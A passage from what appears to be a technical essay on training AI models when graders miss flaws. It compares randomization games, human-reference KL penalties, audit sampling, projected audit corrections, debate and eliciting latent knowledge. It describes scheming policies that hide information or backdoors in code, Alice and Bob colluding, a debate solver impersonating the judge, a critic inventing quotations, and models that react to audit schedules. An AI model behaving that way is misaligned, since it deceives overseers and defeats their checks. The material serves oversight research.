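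Another standard way to force randomness in computer science is to pick a random hash function, which turns any output into a string of k bits, and accept only outputs whose string is all zeros. About one output in 2ᵏ passes, so a large enough k leaves the model little freedom. A trainer could also estimate how many good solutions a task has by raising k until the reward drops. But finding an acceptable output takes about 2ᵏ attempts, which is about a thousand for k = 10 and 10³⁰ for k = 100. Pfau and Irving expect real tasks to need a k in the thousands, because a model can hide information in the spacing, comments and names across hundreds of lines of code.

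### Alice and Bob

Their alternative is a game between two models, based on a suggestion by David Dalrymple. Alice is the policy being trained, and Bob tries to predict and avoid her choices. For each task:

1. Bob chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil", and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice writes an output.
3. If the classifier does not flag her output, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an output with a similar score that the classifier does not flag.

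"Evil" is only a label in the game. Bob doesn't know what is harmful, and he can flag any feature he likes. He can't win by flagging everything, because the fourth step requires him to show that Alice had a good alternative.

With unlimited computing power, Bob's best strategy is to pick one top-scoring output at random and flag all the others. Alice then wins only if she writes the one he left unflagged. Suppose there are four such outputs, and Alice writes one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each. Bob can leave one of the rare ones unflagged and win 90% of the time. If Alice writes all four equally often, he wins only 75% of the time, and she can do no better. She therefore chooses uniformly among the top-scoring outputs at equilibrium.

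Whether a uniform choice is safe depends on what those outputs are. Pfau and Irving assume "symmetric solutions", meaning that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible score. This would hold if each bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without changing much else. From this they conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

That conclusion holds only if each bad output has a different good output near it. Suppose there is one secure patch and ten ways to add a subtle flaw to it. All ten flawed patches are near the same good one, so a uniform random choice among the 11 has only a 1 in 11 chance of picking the good patch. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that they have not defined "near" precisely.

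Under the game, Alice would write all 100 patches in the running example equally often if they were the only top-scoring outputs. The batch would again be worth −110, which is bad but much better than the −2,000 she could cause by writing only flawed patches.

So far the game gives the same answer as an ideal entropy bonus. It may have an advantage because the trainer can restrict Bob's classifiers. Pfau and Irving suggest having Bob write a short prompt, such as "uses an outdated encryption library". The classifier then flags any output to which a language model assigns a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of 20 variables, so Alice gains nothing by randomizing them. If short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, Pfau and Irving expect training to need exponentially less time than with an entropy bonus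 on each token.

But Bob creates a new risk. If he and Alice share a harmful goal, they could cooperate to prevent training from reaching the outputs that would correct that goal.

### Would the game make a good model worse?

Greenblatt objected that if Bob's classifiers can detect harmful outputs, they can presumably also detect harmless ones, since Bob only needs to reverse the label. If Alice would naturally always behave well, Bob can then win every time by flagging good behavior, so the game pushes her to misbehave about half the time. Greenblatt also saw no way to get from a guarantee that about half of the outputs are harmful to a guarantee that almost none are.

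The first reply was that good outputs should vastly outnumber harmful ones among high-scoring outputs. Always behaving well would then be close to choosing uniformly among them, and close to equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this again relies on the ideal maximum-entropy policy, which the short prompts were supposed to replace.

According to a longer reply, the restricted game does differ, but most of Bob's possible prompts have nothing to do with safety. If Alice behaves well, he can win more easily by asking for an unusual but harmless feature, such as an experiment that draws on a particular paper. If she favors a hidden goal, he can win by asking for outputs that don't serve it. Her choices cannot serve many different hidden goals without a visible loss of quality, so the game should limit how consistently she can pursue any one of them.

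The same reply separated three aims:

- Alice's outputs should cover most reasonable approaches.
- Her harmful choices on different tasks should not serve the same hidden goal.
- Harmful outputs of every kind should be rare.

The author thought the first two were plausible but doubted that short prompts could achieve the third for hidden backdoors in code. That gives up much of what Greenblatt asked for. It also limits the game's use in the running example, where flaws are separate and each one subtracts 20 from the total value. If half of the 100 patches were flawed, the batch would be worth 50 − 1,000 = −950. The replies don't show that the restricted game would keep the share of flawed patches below the break-even 4.8%.

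Pfau and Irving had no experimental results when they proposed the game, but one of them described a convincing way to test it. A researcher would first train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it with the game. The game would pass if the rate of holes returned to normal after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. This test would be informative because it measures real flaws instead of entropy.

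### Staying close to human choices

Greenblatt prefers to keep the policy close to what a careful person would do. Partway through an output, a person takes over from the policy and continues as effectively and safely as possible. Another model learns to imitate these continuations, and its probabilities become the reference for a KL penalty. Because people continue from what the policy wrote, the reference also covers situations that would never arise if people worked alone.

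Unlike an entropy bonus, this penalty treats two equally scored outputs differently if people choose one more often than the other. Suppose careful programmers choose an insecure library 1% of the time. A policy that always chooses it incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, while a policy that never chooses it incurs only 0.01. As with any KL penalty, a policy that can adjust each probability separately will have the same share of bad patches among its accepted patches as the reference does. At 1%, a batch would be worth +79.

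The penalty also limits hidden information. If h is the human reference and does not depend on z, then

average over z of KL(π(y | x, z) ‖ h(y | x)) = I(z; y | x) + KL(π(y | x) ‖ h(y | x)).

The last term is never negative, so the hidden information cannot exceed the average KL divergence. If that divergence from the human reference is at most 0.5 nats, each output can contain at most 0.5/ln 2, or about 0.72, bits of hidden information. The fixed rule is the special case in which the reference always makes the same choice, and the random rule is the one in which it chooses by a fair coin flip.

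The penalty is weak where people miss the same flaws as the grader. If programmers split evenly between two libraries because nobody knows one is flawed, always choosing the flawed one incurs a penalty of only 0.69. The reference also has to be trustworthy. Greenblatt was wary of using an untuned language model instead of people, because it might pursue hidden goals or be much less capable than a person.

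One of the post's authors first thought that this penalty had the same problems as an entropy bonus, but withdrew the objection after reading the proposal more closely. The author still had practical concerns, because the method needs a steady supply of human work during training and may limit the policy to human ability. That is a serious limitation for AI research done by models that exceed human ability. The author also asked how long training would take to correct a policy that had already learned to import an insecure package at the start of its code.

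Imitation gives stronger protection on short tasks. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, describes a model that completes a billion classification tasks, such as detecting software bugs, a hundred times faster than people could. The model learns from human answers to a sample of similar tasks. Correcting a deliberately wrong answer during training makes the model less likely to give another, so it can do this only a few times. The write-up estimates that at most about one answer in ten million would be deliberately wrong. This protection depends on the model being unable to tell the training tasks from the others, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that people make too. The write-up also warns that pure imitation may not be competitive enough for many uses.

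### A reward for passing as a better model

Another method replaces the human with a stronger model. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small "student" model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) answers questions, and a "teacher" model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) estimates the probability p that the teacher itself wrote each answer. The student's reward is ln p. The student is not shown the correct answers, and the teacher does not have to write any.

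The researchers trained the student with GRPO on 1,000 questions in each of four areas and averaged the results over three runs. For comparison, they trained students with the teacher's opinion of whether an answer was correct, and with verified answers.

| Test | Untrained | Passing as the teacher | Teacher's opinion of correctness | Verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
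| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| KodCode (programming) | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

One of the three Spider runs that used the teacher's opinion scored zero, which explains that low average.

The reward worked because the teacher was more likely to claim correct answers. To test this, the researchers introduced one small error, such as a changed operator in a program, into each of 100 correct answers per area. The teacher gave the correct version a higher probability in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. Adding a harmless line at the start had a smaller effect. Among programs that failed, the teacher also tended to give higher probabilities to those that passed more checks, so the student could learn from partial progress.

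A second experiment used GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, with one run per area. Three areas improved, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. This teacher had already claimed about 85% of the student's answers before training, so the reward left little room for improvement. The student also drifted into writing its final answers in a mathematical format that the test's scoring program rejected. The reward didn't favor any particular format, and training changed the format in a way nobody intended.

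The method also doesn't reproduce the teacher's mix of choices, because the teacher stays fixed during training and the student gets the most reward by always writing the answer that looks most typical of the teacher. If the teacher uses a secure library 60% of the time and an insecure one 40%, the student could settle on either, depending on which looks more typical. Training the teacher to detect the student's new habits might prevent this, but the researchers leave that for future work.

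The experiments measured only answers that a program could check, so we can't tell from the results whether the reward reduces hidden flaws. It might if the teacher writes safer code than the student and recognizes the difference. But if the teacher often writes a particular security hole itself, including that hole would make a patch look more like the teacher's own work, and the reward would encourage the student to include it.

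## How much checking by a better judge is needed?

Keeping a policy close to people or to a stronger model helps only where they know more than the grader. An audit gets that knowledge directly, for example by having a security specialist spend an afternoon checking one patch. Since audits are expensive, the trainer has to decide how many to run, which outputs to audit, and how to use the results.

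### What a true label rules out

In the running example, the grader accepts all 100 patches, so its verdicts are consistent with 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labeling them good or flawed. Each audit determines one label and halves that number. Ten audits still leave 2⁹⁰ labelings, but training doesn't require knowing every label. The proof that verdicts alone cannot guarantee control works by pairing each labeling with the one that swaps good and flawed, and a single audit rules out one labeling in every pair.

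An audit can also affect patches that nobody audited, because an update that makes one flawed patch less likely usually makes similar patches less likely too, and some of those may be good.

### The projected audit correction

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin design a correction that limits this damage. At each update:

1. Estimate g, the gradient of the acceptance rate. Ordinary training moves the parameters in this direction.
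2. Estimate h, the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, from the errors that the audits found.
3. Remove the part of h that points along g, which leaves h⊥ = h − (g·h/|g|²)·g.
4. Move the parameters along g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, a small correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Accepted outputs are either good or errors, so any probability the correction removes from errors goes to good outputs.

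Take a policy with two parameters. Suppose the gradient for good outputs is (2, −1) and the gradient for accepted errors is h = (2, 1). Then g = (4, 0) and h⊥ = (0, 1), and the rates of change are:

| Update | Good outputs | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (no correction) | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| g − 2h (no projection) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| g − 10h⊥ (projected) | +18 | −2 | +16 |

Both corrections reduce errors equally fast, but the unprojected one gives up most of the progress on good outputs.

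Theorem 5.1 guarantees this behavior under two conditions. First, the probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, and good outputs and accepted errors must both keep nonzero probability. Second, the audits must cover every accepted error that the policy might write. If both conditions hold, errors become rarer and good outputs more common whenever λ|h⊥|² > h·g, which means λ > 8 in the example.

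A further condition gives a bound over time. If |h⊥|²/p stays above κq for some positive constant κ, where p is the acceptance rate and q the bad share, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is the reward's strongest pressure toward errors during training, measured as growth in the log odds of an error. The initial bad share fades, but this pressure can leave a bad share of up to D/(4λκ). At D = 0.5, that upper limit is below the break-even 4.8% only if λκ is above about 2.6.

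That last condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds. The gradient h is proportional to the probability of errors, q, so |h⊥|² shrinks roughly as q², while κq shrinks only as q. A correction with a fixed λ therefore weakens as errors become rare. Moya and colleagues rescaled the correction in their language-model experiment to be at least as long as the optimizer's step.

The better judge can check only some of the outputs, as long as the errors it finds push the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as the errors it misses. If the judge never checks for one kind of flaw, the correction may have no effect on that flaw.

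### Audits in the digit task

The experiment used the digit-copying task, in which ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of answers correct. Each accepted answer now had a fixed chance of being audited. When that chance was a quarter, each discovered error counted four times to account for errors in unaudited answers. The table shows test results after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct (projected) | Accepted errors (projected) | Correct (unprojected) |
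|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing them all. Projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. When all accepted answers were audited, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. The final differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

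These results seem less reassuring when errors do more harm. With the running example's values, 100 accepted outputs would be worth about +64 after full auditing, +7 after auditing a quarter, and −10 after auditing half.

The task was also unusually easy to correct. Nearly every error could come from one habit, copying the hint, so the errors that audits found were a good guide to the rest. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so even quarter auditing found about 1.6 errors among the first 16 outputs. If only 10% of accepted answers had been wrong, the same audits would have found at most 0.4 errors per round, and at 1%, at most one error every 25 rounds. The audits were also perfect, because a program could compute the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that a few true labels can quickly reverse a common, uniform error in a real language model, but it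 provides little evidence about rare flaws of many kinds.

### How many audits to buy

Auditing all 100 patches at 0.5 each and discarding the flawed ones yields 90 − 50 = 40. If a share q of the patches is flawed, the average value per patch is (1 − q) − 0.5 for auditing everything, 1 − 21q for accepting everything, and 0 for discarding everything. Auditing everything is best when q is between 2.5% and 50%. Below that range the audits subtract more value than the damage they prevent, and above it they subtract more than the good patches add.

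Targeting saves most of the auditing work. If the trainer audits only the 30 patches that touch encryption or login code and accepts the other 70, the total is 22 − 15 + 28 = 35. Auditing the other 70 as well would add only 5 points.

A trainer who wants to use thousands of patches from one policy can audit a random sample instead of every patch. If the bad share is 1/21 or higher, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is at most (20/21)ⁿ. That bound falls below 5% at n = 62, so 62 clean audits give 95% confidence that the bad share is below break-even. The audits subtract 31 points in total, however many patches the policy goes on to write. If a flaw lost 200 points instead of 20, the same confidence would take 601 clean audits.

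This test rejects many good policies. A policy with a bad share of 1% is worth +0.79 per patch but has only a 54% chance of passing. A test that allows one flaw in 98 audits gives the same confidence and passes that policy 74% of the time. If an audit catches only half of all flaws, the number of clean audits the trainer needs rises to 125.

The result holds only for the policy that produced the sample. If an update moves 3% of the policy's probability between outputs, the error rate can rise by up to three percentage points, and the digit task showed that such increases can add up quickly. A trainer therefore needs a fresh sample from the final policy, because the audits used for corrections during training covered earlier versions.

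### Rare inspections and large penalties

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an authority can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. If a flawed patch earns 1 when nobody audits it and −F when an audit catches it, its average reward at audit rate a is negative when F > (1 − a)/a. The penalty must therefore exceed 9 at an audit rate of 10%, and 99 at 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for declining under imperfect detection, with a as the share of errors caught.

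The same averages apply in gradient training, but a policy learns from the penalties it receives, not from a published schedule. The reward for a flawed patch averages zero both at an audit rate of 1% with a penalty of 99 and at an audit rate of 50% with a penalty of 1, but its variance is 99 at the lower rate and 1 at the higher. Estimating the average equally precisely therefore takes about 99 times as many flawed patches at the 1% rate, and most of them earn full reward.

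GRPO also limits the effect of a large penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group where five of eight patches pass and three fail, if one of the five is flawed, it has an advantage of +0.77 without an audit. If an audit catches it, its advantage stays above −2.65, however large the penalty. Its average advantage can therefore be negative only if the audit rate is above 0.77/(0.77 + 2.65), or about 23%. A huge penalty also raises the advantage of the three failing patches to about +0.38, so training reinforces them. Removing the division restores Becker's trade-off between audit rate and penalty size, but also brings back its noise.

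Robert Townsend's 1979 model of lending offers one way to choose which outputs to inspect. A lender cannot see a borrower's profits without paying for an audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who claim they can't pay, because only they could gain by lying. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better. A trainer could similarly have the policy mark each patch "safe" or "possibly flawed", give a higher reward for "safe", and audit only patches marked "safe".

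A capable model that learns about the audits might respond to the threat itself, as offenders do in Becker's model of crime. It might then also respond to signs that no audit is coming, so the trainer should wait until the model has finished its outputs and then randomly choose which ones to audit.

### Qualities that no check covers

An audit that follows a checklist can have blind spots of its own. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their model, an AI agent divides a limited budget of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. A quality with true importance w gets the weight

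- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it with reward weight r,
- (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Here λ is the degree to which the agent pursues the evaluation rather than the developer's real goal. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a quality the evaluation doesn't cover, and usually puts in less. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers one of them with r = w. Ideally, each would get half the effort. At λ = 0.5 the agent puts 20% of its effort into the uncovered quality, and at λ = 0.9 it puts in only 1%.

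They also argue that adding tools makes the problem worse, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality, an agent with 10 tools has 55 qualities to check and one with 100 tools has 5,050. With two checks per tool, the share of qualities checked falls from 36% to 4%.

If a judge's single score for the whole result equaled the output's true total worth, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort ideally. Wang and Huang's objection that a single score covers only one dimension is therefore too strong. The problem is qualities that never affect the score. An audit that runs through a fixed list has this problem, unlike one that really establishes whether a patch is good. Randomly picking which qualities to inspect for each patch would at least give every quality on a longer list some weight.

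### Combining cheap and expensive labels

Since good audits are scarce, it matters how far a trainer can stretch them with cheaper judgments. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with older models on ordinary language tasks. They trained Llama-3 8B to classify answers, first on labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They set the price of a cheap label at $0.10 and of a correct one at $1. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

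- Up to $64, cheap labels only.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture.
- From $1,024, correct labels only.

Accuracy with the best split rose from about 70% at $65 to 77% at $257 and 87% at $4,097. Using the correct labels on the examples where the half-trained model was least certain raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error.

Cheap labels helped because they were right more often than chance on the relevant question. They may carry no information about hidden flaws, since the cheap grader approves flawed and sound patches alike. A reward model can still learn from them what a working patch looks like. The expensive labels should then go to patches that the cheap grader accepts, because those are the only patches where it misses the difference between flawed and sound.

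### Debate

Another way to get a better judge is to help a weak one. In debate, a solver proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides after reading both. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to be both solver and critic, while the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

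| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, which is valuable because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, and the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

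Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate under the stronger judge.

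Further experiments suggest that the judge was the bottleneck. The same policy learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on correct labels, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict.

For the flawed patches, debate should help most when the reviewer lacks time, because a critic can point to the line that matters. It can also help a reviewer who lacks skill, if the critic can explain a timing attack in terms the reviewer can check. It cannot help if the reviewer has no way to tell real objections from invented ones, because a critic who earns reward for every rejection will produce both.

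### When the best judge is blind too

Sometimes no available judge can recognize the harm. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses how to proceed in that case, using its puzzle of the diamond, the fooled camera and the honest reporter. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. To predict a tampered camera's video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, and the reporter should reveal it.

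When a reporter is trained on cases where people know the answer, it can do equally well by answering honestly or by predicting what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the "direct translator" and the other the "human simulator". If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better. More audits by the same judges therefore can't be relied on to select the translator.

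Adding cameras is a sensible precaution, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to guard against one's own AI system.

Since then, researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge from its activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes to the activations. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had installed the errors themselves, with a clear trigger, in models that could already answer correctly. Later work trains a second model to interpret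 the activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an alternate persona inside the model that can use the model's internal states directly.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, change the prompt instead. During training, each prompt describes how unreliable the grader is, and after training, the prompt describes an ideal grader. In one test, a model judged users' answers to addition problems and was rewarded for agreeing with wrong ones. The size of the reward depended on how "suggestible" the prompt said the grader was. When the prompt described a grader with no suggestibility, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, but three of the nine runs failed to improve. The grader was also not fully blind to the difference between correcting and agreeing, since correcting the user earned more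 reward in half of the suggestibility range used in training. The method also requires the trainer to describe the grader's weakness, which is hard when nobody knows what the grader is missing.

Both experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. A reporter that only simulates a well-informed person would also pass such tests, so passing them doesn't show what a method would report about a flaw that no person can recognize.
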